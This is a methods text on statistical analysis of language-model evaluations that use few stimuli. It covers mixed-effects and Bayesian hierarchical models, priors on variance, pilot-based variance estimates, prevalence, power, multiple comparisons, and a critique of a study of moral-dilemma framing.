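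Comparing quantiles shows where the distributions differ. Rousselet and Wilcox propose the hierarchical shift function, which compares the nine deciles (the 10th to 90th percentiles) within each participant and then tests each decile across participants, with Hochberg's correction for nine tests. In their simulations, it detected a uniform shift more often than comparing means did, because the lower end of a skewed distribution varies less. With six stimuli and exact tests, however, no p-value can be below 0.031, so after Hochberg's correction either all nine deciles are significant or none is. It is more practical to test one quantile, chosen in advance, and plot the rest.

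A test on averages can miss a change that affects only some replies. In simulations without differences between animals, Ruszczycki and colleagues made only the small protrusions grow. A t-test on the animals' averages missed this 35% of the time, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test missed it 0.5% of the time. They suggest checking such a result by calculating each animal's share of measurements in the affected range. For replies, this could be the share under 50 words for each stimulus.

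### When the answer changes too

Pressure can change the average length of replies by changing how often they give the target answer. Suppose replies that give the target answer have 100 words and all others have 200, under either wording. In the running example, the target rate rises by 23.75 percentage points, so the average length falls by 23.75 words. Pressure caused this fall without making either kind of reply shorter.

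Comparing only the replies that gave the target answer does not remove this effect, because those replies come from a different mix of stimuli in each condition. Suppose the length of a reply depends only on the stimulus and equals the neutral length in the table above. B supplies half of the 40 neutral target answers, while A supplies more than a third of the 97 pressured ones. The average length would be 166 words for the neutral group and 154 for the pressured group, a fall of 7%, even though pressure did not change the length of any reply.

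Comparing replies within each stimulus fixes the mix but not the selection. Let L be the length of a reply, and let T be 1 if it gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. For one stimulus in one condition,

mean of L when T = 1, minus the overall mean of L = Cov(L, T)/P(T = 1).

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) derives the same identity for studies of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. Some of these studies keep only the correct answers, which raised the measured score by 7.4 points in the paper's main experiment. Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 43% of that increase, and the rest remained among problems with the same number of operations.

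The division by P(T = 1) matters because pressure changes that probability, which for A is 10% under neutral wording and 90% under pressure. Suppose that in both conditions, reply lengths have a standard deviation of 60 words and a correlation of 0.2 with giving the target answer. Target answers would then average 36 words longer than all replies under neutral wording, but only 4 words longer than all replies under pressure. Comparing target answers alone would therefore make pressured replies look 32 words shorter, even if pressure had no effect on the overall average length.

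The direction of this bias is hard to predict. Across three datasets in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning than right ones. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports only a weak link between reasoning length and sycophancy, and its direction varies across models and kinds of pressure. In *The Granularity Gap*, longer replies had somewhat higher sycophancy scores overall (correlation 0.18), but the correlation within prompt categories ranged from −0.16 for users seeking praise to 0.55 for appeals to authority.

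The main comparison should therefore include every reply, and the lengths for each answer should be reported separately as description. To study the link between length and answers, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning* (2025) drew 16 replies per question and subtracted the question's average length from the length of each reply. This prevents hard questions from creating the link, but it doesn't show whether length affects the answer or the answer affects length.

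Measuring the effect of response length requires an experiment that changes it. When Lee allowed Qwen3-4B 256 tokens, complete replies corrected 47% of wrong answers and cut-off replies corrected 19%, but the complete replies may have come from easier questions. The comparison between limits of 96 and 1,024 tokens avoids this problem because it uses the same questions for both. It still can't fully isolate the effect of length, because a model with only 96 tokens also has less room to reason before it answers.

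## Estimating the variation between stimuli when there are few of them

The t interval for the running example depends on the mean of the six effects and their standard deviation, 30.3 points. A standard deviation estimated from six effects is very imprecise. Mixed-effects models, Bayesian priors and data from earlier experiments can all help, but each adds its own assumptions.

### How uncertain the standard deviation is

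If the effects are normally distributed with true standard deviation σ, and s is the standard deviation of the n effects in the experiment, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for σ therefore runs from

s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅),

where the subscripts mark quantiles of that distribution.

| Stimuli | Lower limit, as a multiple of s | Upper limit, as a multiple of s |
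|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 2.45 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 1.70 |
| 24 | 0.78 | 1.40 |
| 60 | 0.85 | 1.22 |

In the running example, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 19 to 74 points. The upper limit is rough, because normally distributed effects with a standard deviation of 74 points would often exceed 100 points, the largest possible change in a rate.

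The quantities calculated from the standard deviation are just as uncertain. The intraclass correlation for the paired effect, estimated earlier at 0.26, could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.69, and the design effect from about 5 to 28. A follow-up experiment with a standard error of 5 points would need 37 stimuli if the standard deviation is 30.3, but anywhere from about 15 to about 220 across its interval.

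*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* used a mixed-effects model to attribute 36% of the variance in originality to its ten plastic-bottle prompts, with an interval about one percentage point wide. If the ten prompts are a sample from a normal population and the other sources of variance stay fixed, the same formula gives a much wider interval, from about 21% to 66%.

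### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects logistic model analyses all 480 responses at once. For stimulus i, let x be 0 under neutral wording and 1 under pressure, and let p be the target rate. The model is

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + uᵢ + (β₁ + vᵢ)x.

The random intercept uᵢ lets stimuli differ in their baseline, and the random slope vᵢ lets them differ in how they respond to pressure. Both come from normal distributions with a mean of zero. The software estimates β₀, β₁, the two standard deviations and the correlation between uᵢ and vᵢ. The last three describe differences between stimuli, and it has only six stimuli to estimate them from.

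β₁ is the change in log-odds for a typical stimulus, which is a different estimand from the average change in percentage points. Stimulus C went from 0 target answers to 6, a rise of only 15 points, but its observed change in log-odds is infinite. Adding half a response to every count gives C a change of 2.7, larger than B's 1.7.

With that adjustment, the six changes in log-odds average 1.61, with a standard error of 0.66, which puts the mean 2.45 standard errors from zero. Software for logistic mixed models usually compares this ratio with a normal distribution, which gives p = 0.014. A t distribution with five degrees of freedom gives p = 0.058, because it allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only six values. An analysis that uses a mixed model still needs to allow for that uncertainty.

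A more visible problem is a variance estimate of exactly zero. The software in effect subtracts the expected sampling noise from the observed spread of the effects, and reports zero if the result is negative. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 10 points, with as much sampling noise as in the running example, about 14% of experiments with six stimuli would give an estimate of zero. If the standard deviation were 5 points, 38% would. When the estimate is zero, the fitted model has the same effect for every stimulus, so its standard error is too small. In the 10-point case, the standard error would be about 3.2 points when the correct value is 5.2.

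The fitting procedure may also fail to converge on a solution. This is more likely in complex designs. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* points out that the number of parameters for the random effects grows quadratically with the number of effects. An experiment that crosses two kinds of pressure with two answer formats has an intercept and three slopes for each stimulus, so the model has to estimate four variances and six correlations.

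Researchers often respond by simplifying the model. *Letter and word identification in the fovea and parafovea* first removed the correlations, then the slopes for interactions, then the slopes with the smallest variance, which was often zero. With six stimuli, this routine can remove the term that lets the effect of pressure differ between stimuli.

Leaving that slope out causes false positives. A model with only random intercepts allows for different baselines but assumes that pressure changes the log-odds equally for every stimulus. In the running example, it would give an estimate more than six standard errors from zero, close to the result of shuffling labels within stimuli. That result applies only to the fixed set of stimuli, although the term "random effects" suggests that it extends to new ones.

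Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argued for the maximal model, which includes every random slope the design justifies. Their simulations varied the number of items, whether each item appeared in both conditions and whether there was a real effect. *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models* reports that the maximal model performed well on both false positives and power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

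Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, replied that this protection reduces statistical power. They simulated reaction times for 50 people and 20 items. When the effect did not vary between people or items, the maximal model gave false positives 3.0% of the time at a nominal 5%, and detected a real effect 36.4% of the time. The corresponding rates for the model with only random intercepts were 5.1% and 45.5%. They also warned that an overcomplicated model often estimates correlations of exactly −1 or +1, which are meaningless. They recommended starting with the maximal model and removing terms that do not clearly improve the fit, using a lenient significance threshold of 0.2.

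Both sides would keep the slope in the running example, where the variance of the effects is about 15 times what sampling noise would produce. They disagree when the variation is small, which is when a test based on six stimuli is unreliable. If the true standard deviation were 10 points, an F-test at the 0.2 threshold would still lead us to drop the slope in about 27% of experiments. When the claim is about new stimuli, keeping the slope is safer, although it reduces power.

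A mixed model may not be needed. If every cell has the same number of samples, a linear mixed model with random slopes gives the same test of the mean effect as a paired t-test on the stimulus averages, unless it estimates the slope variance as zero. A mixed model is more useful when sample sizes differ, or when the researcher wants to include several language models or properties of the stimuli.

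### The beta-binomial model

The binomial distribution assumes that all samples have the same target rate. The beta-binomial model gives each stimulus its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Bowyer and colleagues used this version in their simulation of clustered questions:

- θ, the overall rate, has a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
- d, which controls how similar the stimuli are, has a Gamma(1, 1) prior.
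- θₜ, the rate for stimulus t, comes from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).
- The number of target answers for stimulus t is binomial with rate θₜ.

The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(d + 1). A large d means that all stimuli have similar rates. When d is small, most rates are near 0 or 1. For the pressured condition of the running example, a correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a d of about 1.

To fit the model, Bowyer and colleagues draw many pairs of θ and d from the priors. They weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts, resample the pairs using those weights, and take the middle 95% of the θ values. This method takes a few lines of code and avoids the convergence failures of mixed models.

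Bowyer and colleagues describe their priors on performance as broad and non-informative. The prior on d is less neutral, because it puts 95% of its probability on intraclass correlations between 0.21 and 0.98. A correlation of 0.05 would require a d of 19, and the prior probability of a value that large is about 6 in a billion. With six stimuli whose true rates were very similar, the interval would be too wide.

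This version describes one condition. Fitting it separately to neutral and pressured responses would ignore the pairing between them, so the running example requires a model of the effects themselves.

### Priors when there are few groups

A Bayesian hierarchical model treats each measured effect as the stimulus's true effect plus sampling noise, and the true effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The researcher gives τ a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the data are considered. The model then averages over plausible values of τ instead of using a single estimate.

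The model also pulls individual effects towards the mean, more strongly when a stimulus has few samples. Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage. In the running example, A's effect would shrink from 80 points to about 77. With five samples per cell and the same observed rates, it would shrink to about 63.

With many stimuli, the prior on τ hardly matters, but with six it can change the conclusion. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, examined several priors that statisticians had treated as neutral. A common choice was an inverse-gamma distribution for τ² with both parameters set to a small number such as 0.001. When τ may be close to zero, the results depend strongly on that number. A uniform prior on τ avoids this problem but needs at least three groups to give a usable answer. Gelman worried that with four or five groups it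 would tend to overestimate τ.

Gelman illustrated this with coaching programmes for a university admissions test at eight schools. With a uniform prior, the data supported values of τ below about 20 test points, with a tail of larger values. An inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 1 gave much lower values of τ and pulled the schools' estimated effects closer together.

For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommended the half-t family, whose density is proportional to

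[1 + (τ/A)²/ν]^(−(ν + 1)/2) for τ ≥ 0.

A sets the scale and ν controls how quickly the tail falls. With ν = 1 this is the half-Cauchy distribution, which is flat near zero and has a long tail, so the data can still outweigh it if the effects vary more than expected. Polson and Scott (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, also argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation than inverse-gamma priors, but the inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

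For the running example, a normal model with equal sampling noise for every stimulus gives the following intervals.

| Prior on τ | 95% interval for the mean effect (points) |
|---|---:|
| Half-normal, scale 10 points | 5 to 43 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 10 points | −4 to 51 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 25 points | −6 to 53 |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 points | −12 to 60 |

The half-normal prior is the positive half of a normal distribution. With a scale of 10 points, it puts 95% of its probability on values of τ below 20, although the six effects have a standard deviation of 30. Its thin tail lowers the estimate of τ enough that the interval excludes zero. With a half-Cauchy prior of the same scale, the interval includes zero, and increasing that scale to 25 makes little further difference.

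A researcher who reports only the first row is reporting the prior as much as the data. The write-up should give the prior in percentage points and the interval under at least two other priors, including one with a long tail. Plotting the prior for τ beside its posterior shows how much the six stimuli contributed. If the conclusion changes between reasonable priors, the abstract should mention it. Gelman treats any such prior as provisional and advises changing it if the results contradict what the researcher already knows. With six stimuli, changing the prior is risky unless the researcher also reports the original result.

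### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has released free software for hierarchical Bayesian models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it in *HiBayES* as suitable for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They recommend prior predictive checks, which simulate data from the priors alone to see whether the results look plausible.

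In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and put overall performance midway between them, whereas a simple average over all questions would give more weight to reasoning. But two domains provide almost no information about how much domains in general vary. The prior for that variation was a half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, while the two estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.3. The interval for overall performance therefore depends heavily on the prior.

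Luettgau and colleagues object to averaging repeated samples before the analysis, because it removes variation and can lead to overconfidence. Their objection doesn't apply to a standard error computed from six stimulus averages, which already includes the sampling noise. They also propose treating two models' performance as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can mislead when there are few stimuli, because an interval may be wide enough to contain the other only because there is too little data.

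Luettgau and colleagues' strongest result concerns GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, which each model attempted about ten times. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model predicted these results better than a binomial one, and they recommend the beta-binomial for agent evaluations.

Buran and Čadek reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (ICML 2026), using a Rasch model, which predicts success from an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. They added one parameter for overdispersion, which is variation beyond what the binomial distribution allows. This greatly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The ranking of agents hardly changed (correlation at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

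*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, found the same pattern. Adding overdispersion to its Rasch model improved a measure of predictive accuracy by 155, with a standard error of 21. Letting vulnerabilities also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones did not detectably improve it further.

Overdispersion in these models is similar in function to the random slope. A Rasch model without overdispersion assumes that a task is equally hard for every agent after accounting for ability, much as an intercept-only model assumes that pressure has the same effect on every stimulus. Ignoring the extra variation may leave the averages in the right order, but it makes them look more precise than they are.

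*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, another ICML 2026 paper, compared Bayesian hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap. The Bayesian estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a tight prior would also keep them stable.

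### Borrowing the variance from other data

When six stimuli are too few to estimate how much stimuli vary, another data set might provide the estimate. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether an intraclass correlation from earlier data could predict the precision of a new evaluation. The formulas were standard, but Qiu checked them against real results not used in the estimate.

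The first test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. Qiu compared sets of 100 problems drawn from different numbers of templates. The standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Pilot data from 15 original questions gave a median intraclass correlation of 0.74.

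Based on the square root of the design effect, concentrating the problems on ten templates was expected to multiply the standard deviation by 2.77. The measured figure on the held-out questions was 3.52. The prediction was too low because the 100-template comparison set included a large share of the available templates, which made its score unusually stable. After Qiu accounted for the limited pool and the mix of difficulty levels, the prediction rose to 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and individual predictions had errors from −13% to +16%.

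The second test used SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. The pilot needed no new runs because earlier results were public. Results from ten randomly chosen submissions predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the 40 tasks in each evaluation came from at least two repositories. Predictions from three submissions were nearly as accurate. Repositories differed much less than templates, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.037.

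Qiu then multiplied the width of ordinary 95% intervals by the square root of the design effect, calculated from the pilot correlation. The table compares the coverage of these intervals with that of a cluster bootstrap, which uses only the evaluated problems.

| Design | Cluster bootstrap | Interval widened with pilot data |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 85% | 93% |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 53% | 94% |
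| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 0% | 94–95% |

With one repository, the bootstrap interval has zero width, but an interval that ignored the repositories covered the target 83% of the time.

The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts solves a problem. Widened intervals covered the true value 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot correlation for this measure ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on how the questions were divided. Qiu suggests that the pilot was too small, or that the simple widening factor misses features of the design that matter more for pass@16. With 24 pilot questions instead of 15, coverage rose to only 88% and 82%. Qiu recommends marking such intervals as uncalibrated.

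Qiu first split the templates into pilot and test data separately at each difficulty level, so different versions of the same original question could end up in both sets. This overlap made an earlier version of the result look slightly better. For the same reason, a researcher who paraphrases a few scenarios has to keep all versions of a scenario in the same set.

A good fit also does not show what causes the variation. When Qiu grouped MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty, the formula predicted the loss of precision reasonably well. But the loss came from the changing mix of subjects and difficulty levels, and disappeared when Qiu held the mix fixed.

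A pilot with few sources also gives an imprecise estimate of the variation between them. With six GSM-Symbolic questions, prediction errors ranged from −38% to +20%, and Qiu recommends at least 15 questions. The 15-question pilot took 2,560 requests, more than the 1,600 needed for one evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the researcher reuses the estimate.

Reusing a variance estimate assumes that the variance is similar in the new setting. The GSM-Symbolic test examined transfer between questions for the same model, and the SWE-bench test examined transfer between submissions on the same tasks. Although many of those submissions share a base model or an agent, their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. Qiu does not claim that a correlation from one model will apply to another. For a test of pressure, the reused estimate must also be for the paired effect.

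Suppose the researcher in the running example had already tested 30 other stimuli from the same paradigm, with 40 samples per cell. If the effects of those stimuli also had a standard deviation of 30.3 points, using that figure with 29 degrees of freedom would narrow the interval from −8 to 56 points to −2 to 49. If their standard deviation were 20 points, the interval would be 7 to 40, which excludes zero. But with a true standard deviation of 20, six new effects would vary as much as those of A to F only about 4% of the time, which is a reason to doubt that the earlier variance applies to A to F.

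## What a handful of stimuli can and cannot establish

The running example clearly shows that pressure can change this model's answers, but it provides little evidence about how many questions of this kind pressure would affect. The table orders four claims by how much evidence they need.

| Claim | What it needs | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Pressured wording can change the answer | One stimulus with many samples | A rises by 80 points (95% interval 67 to 93) |
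| It raises the target rate across these six stimuli | Many samples of all six | Mean rise of 23.75 points (17.5 to 30) |
| It changes the answer for most stimuli of this kind | Many stimuli, each with enough samples for its own test | Detectable in 3 of 6, which fits a true share of 14% to 81% |
| It raises the rate by a given amount, on average, for stimuli of this kind | Many stimuli, and an estimate of how much they vary | Mean rise of 23.75 points (−8 to 56) |

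### Existence, and consistency within the set

Target answers to stimulus A rose from 4 to 36. Fisher's exact test, which compares two such counts, gives a p-value below one in a trillion, so no second stimulus is needed to show that the effect exists. Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, make the same argument about monkeys. They think one animal is enough to prove that an effect exists, just as one talking dog would be enough to justify publishing a report. Neuroscientists traditionally repeat a finding in a second animal.

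An existence claim still has to be corrected for the number of stimuli tried. If the researcher tried 100 stimuli and reported only the one with the largest effect, they should multiply its p-value by 100. A's result would easily remain significant after that correction.

A harder problem is that one stimulus shows only that this particular change of text changed the answers, and the two versions may differ in more than pressure. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) gives an example from a psychology experiment with 20 pairs of stories. People found it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. The largest effect came from the pair about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to get him help, a motive the experiment was not meant to test.

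Simonsohn therefore wants researchers to choose stimuli that rule out rival explanations, without worrying much about whether they represent a population. On this view, five to ten stimuli can be more than enough. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, by Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, gives this advice and proposes a documented procedure for choosing stimuli. This is a good defence of small sets only if the stimuli have different weaknesses. Six stimuli that all apply pressure with the same ambiguous sentence would share a confound.

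A rise "across these six stimuli" can also mean a rise on average or a rise on every stimulus. The data support a rise on average, since the average effect over the set is well above zero. They don't support a rise on every stimulus, because separate Fisher tests give p-values below 0.05 only for A, B and C, and only A and B remain significant after Holm's correction for six tests.

### How common the effect is

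In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend a long tradition in psychology of testing a few people thoroughly and treating each as a separate replication. By the same logic, six well-sampled stimuli are six replications. How far the results generalise depends on prevalence, the share of the population that shows the effect.

Even if all six stimuli truly show an effect, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its prevalence in the population of stimuli runs from 54% to 100%, so the effect could still be absent from nearly half of that population. Raising the lower limit to 90% would take about 35 stimuli, all showing the effect.

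In practice the researcher sees test results, some of which may be false positives. Fries and Maris allow for this with a method called conjunction analysis. If each of N units gives a significant result at level α, the lower bound γ for the prevalence solves

0.05 = [α + (1 − α)γ]ᴺ.

With α = 0.05, two units give a bound of 18%, three give 34%, six give 59% and thirty give 90%. The bound for six is a little above 54% because it is one-sided. Fries and Maris consider 50% the lowest useful bound, which requires five units.

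*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) gives a version that also works when some tests are not significant. A randomly chosen unit gives a significant result with probability α + (1 − α)γ, where α is the test's false positive rate and γ is the prevalence, so the number of significant results is binomial. With a uniform prior on γ, the three significant results out of six in the running example give a most likely prevalence of 47%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 81%. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* (Ince, Kay and Schyns, 2022) reports that showing a prevalence of at least 25% takes 6 significant units out of 10, or 10 out of 20.

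This prevalence is the share of stimuli that would give a significant result in the same experiment, so it depends on the number of samples. If the observed rates stayed the same, five of the six effects would be significant with 400 samples per cell, and all six with 4,000, including F, where pressure lowers the rate. A claim that "most stimuli show the effect" therefore needs to state the direction of the effect and the smallest change that counts.

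An effect can also be prevalent when its mean is close to zero. Ince, Paton and colleagues simulated 50 people whose true effects averaged zero but varied widely. With 500 trials each, 32 people had significant effects and the estimated prevalence was 62%, but a t-test on the mean was not significant. If pressure moves some answers towards the target and others away from it, the mean alone would not show that.

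For some measures, a test of the mean can't support a claim about prevalence. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, examined brain studies that test whether a classifier's average accuracy is above chance. True accuracy can't be below chance, so the average can equal chance only if nobody shows an effect. Rejecting that null hypothesis therefore shows only that some people do. The same applies to the excess flip rate, because its true value is the squared difference (p − q)², which can't be negative. A significant average excess shows only that some stimuli respond to pressure, even if the test treated stimuli as a random sample.

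Laurens (2022) is more optimistic in *The statistical power of three monkeys*. Suppose 90% of animals give the typical result and 10% give a misleading one. Requiring two animals to agree leads to a wrong conclusion 1% of the time and to no conclusion 18% of the time. Accepting the result shown by at least two of three animals always gives a conclusion, which is wrong only 2.8% of the time. However, the calculation assumes that one result is typical. That may be reasonable for the anatomy of a monkey's brain, but researchers who question a language model are usually trying to find out whether it has a typical response to pressure.

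### Power

With six stimuli, a two-sided exact test reaches significance only if all six effects have the same sign. The power is therefore 0.9⁶, or 53%, if 90% of stimuli show an effect in the expected direction, and 26% if 80% do.

| Stimuli | Same-sign effects the sign test requires | Power if 90% move the expected way | Power if 80% do |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 6 | 53% | 26% |
| 8 | 8 | 43% | 17% |
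| 9 | 8 | 77% | 44% |
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 38% |
| 12 | 10 | 89% | 56% |
| 20 | 15 | 99% | 80% |

The sign test has less power with eight stimuli than with six because it still rejects the null hypothesis only if every effect goes in the same direction, and two more stimuli could produce an exception. The sign-flip test is less affected because with eight stimuli it can reject even if one small effect goes in the wrong direction.

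These percentages refer to measured effects, so extra samples help when the true effects are small. With rates like E's, 5% and 10%, we would measure a rise only about three times in four with 40 samples per cell, but more than 99% of the time with 400.

When effects differ between stimuli, taking more samples per stimulus adds little power. Suppose the measured effects are normally distributed with the mean and standard deviation of the running example, 23.75 and 30.3 points. Each measured effect is positive with probability 0.78, and the exact test on six stimuli has 23% power. Unlimited samples per stimulus would raise this to 25%. A t-test would need about 15 stimuli for 80% power, or about 75 if the true mean were 10 points. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* mentions simulations in which experiments on people may need more than 100 stimuli to detect smaller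 effects.

Lin advises planning the sample size around independent units because planning around the number of responses is far too optimistic. Lin also warns that model responses often vary less than people's, so a standard power formula can imply that a tiny sample is enough.

### Why significant results exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. An experiment with six stimuli can succeed only when all six effects happen to have the same sign, and sets like that tend to have unusually large effects. For normal effects with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average estimate among experiments with six positive effects is

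μ + σφ(μ/σ)/Φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative probability. With a true mean of 23.75 points, the significant estimates average 35. With a true mean of 10 points they average 28, nearly three times the truth, and only about 6% of experiments produce one.

The exaggeration arises when people publish, cite or build on the significant experiments and forget the others, even though the researcher did nothing wrong in any of them. It also misleads anyone planning a follow-up, because a study designed to detect a 28-point effect will be much too small if the true effect is 10. With 24 stimuli and a true mean of 23.75 points, a t-test would have about 96% power, and its significant estimates would average about 24 points, close to the true mean.

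### Several paradigms at once

Many papers test several behaviours, such as agreement under pressure, framing and the order of options, with a few stimuli for each. Testing five behaviours at the 5% level gives up to a 23% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.05/5 = 0.01. Holm's method also starts at 0.01, for the smallest p-value, but relaxes the threshold after each significant result.

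With six stimuli per paradigm, no exact p-value can be below 0.031, so neither method would declare any paradigm significant even if all 30 effects were positive and very large. With eight stimuli per paradigm, the minimum is 0.0078, which is low enough for a paradigm to pass. In general, a paradigm can pass only if 2/2ⁿ ≤ 0.05/k, where n is the number of stimuli per paradigm and k is the number of paradigms, so each doubling of k requires one more stimulus per paradigm. Passing is still hard with eight stimuli, because a sign test has only the 43% power shown above.

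A researcher who has only six stimuli per paradigm has several alternatives, each with a price.

- One test over all 30 stimuli, fixed in advance, has plenty of power. A sign test needs 21 effects in the same direction, which happens 94% of the time if 80% of stimuli move the expected way. But it can't show which paradigms produced the result, and two strong ones might carry the other three. It also treats the 30 effects as independent. For a claim about paradigms in general, there are only five units and the smallest p-value is 0.0625.
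- Testing the paradigms in an order fixed beforehand allows the full 5% level for each, as long as the researcher stops at the first failure. A promising result later in the list then counts for nothing. If 90% of stimuli move the expected way, all five paradigms pass only 4% of the time.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. If at least four of the five paradigms reach 0.031, they all pass. If only three do, none passes. The guarantee is weaker, and Lin reserves the method for exploratory tests.
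- A hierarchical model shrinks each paradigm's estimate towards the overall mean. Suppose the mean is 20 points, one paradigm shows 50 with a standard error of 12.4, and paradigms truly vary with a standard deviation of 10. The model would report about 32 points for that paradigm. This reduces exaggeration, but it understates a paradigm that really is different, and five paradigms give little information about how much shrinkage is right.

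Lin plans to name one or a few primary comparisons in advance, apply Holm's method to those, and label everything else exploratory. With six stimuli per paradigm, Lin has to limit the primary comparisons to one.

### Two dilemmas per domain

Elkins and Chun's study of moral dilemmas shows how a large data set can rest on few stimuli. They asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". The design has 14 dilemmas, each in four framings, with 30 samples per framing from each model, for a total of 26,880 generations. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four framings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

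The average index was 0.65 for the two financial dilemmas and 0.36 for the two medical ones. Two of the four dilemmas can be labelled financial in six ways, so even if both financial dilemmas scored higher than both medical ones, the exact two-sided p-value would be 2/6, or 0.33, regardless of the number of samples or models.

The comparison is also between the highest and lowest of seven domains, selected after the results were known. Suppose domain has no effect, and the averages for individual dilemmas are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of seven two-dilemma averages would still be about 0.29, which is the gap Elkins and Chun found. With six dilemmas per domain, 42 in all, an exact test comparing any two domains could reach significance after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs.

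The index also mismeasures endorsement, because it counts disagreement with "should not rob" as endorsement of robbery. People read a sample of the replies and found that 39 of the 102 the index had counted as endorsements were something else, most often opposition.

Elkins and Chun rightly call the domain gap exploratory, but they later use it to propose stricter limits for some domains. Under their proposal, a model could give medical judgements without human review if its index is below 0.20, while financial, business and military uses would require an index below 0.10. Although they describe these limits as illustrative and not validated, there is no reason to set different limits unless the gap is real.

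The existence claim is much better supported, because every model's index was higher than in all 2,000 simulations in which framing had no effect. Elkins and Chun present it as a deliberately minimal claim. In a table, they limit it to the tested prompts and reject the broader claim that open-weight models in general are unsafe for this kind of use.

### Why more models do not replace more stimuli

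Sixteen models and two financial dilemmas make 32 combinations, but all 16 models get the same two dilemmas. If something odd about the robbery dilemma makes models contradict themselves, adding a seventeenth model won't correct for it, because that model would get the same dilemma.

For a fixed group of k models and n stimuli, ignoring sampling noise, the variance of the average effect is

τₛ²/n + τₛₘ²/(nk).

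Here τₛ² is the variation between stimuli that all the models share, and τₛₘ² is the variation specific to one model on one stimulus. Adding models shrinks only the second term. Suppose τₛ² and τₛₘ² are each half of the between-stimulus variance of 0.086 in the running example. With six stimuli, going from one model to 16 lowers the standard error from 0.120 to 0.087. Keeping one model and doubling the stimuli to 12 lowers it to 0.085.

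A test across models instead checks whether models differ on the stimuli used. In Elkins and Chun's hand-coded sample, the written reasoning sometimes contradicted the stated decision. They compared the rate of such conflicts in four small open-weight models with the rate in the other 12. With 1,820 ways to choose four models out of 16, the exact one-sided p-value was 0.003. This is good evidence that the two groups differ on these dilemmas, but it does not extend to other dilemmas. The four models also differ from the rest in size and in how the researchers ran them.

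Models are hard to treat as independent samples, since many share training data or a developer. Lin suggests using about 20 or more models to get a stable estimate of how models vary, and treats results from fewer than five as describing only those models. Lin also thinks it is better to generalise from questions drawn from a defined population than from a few models.

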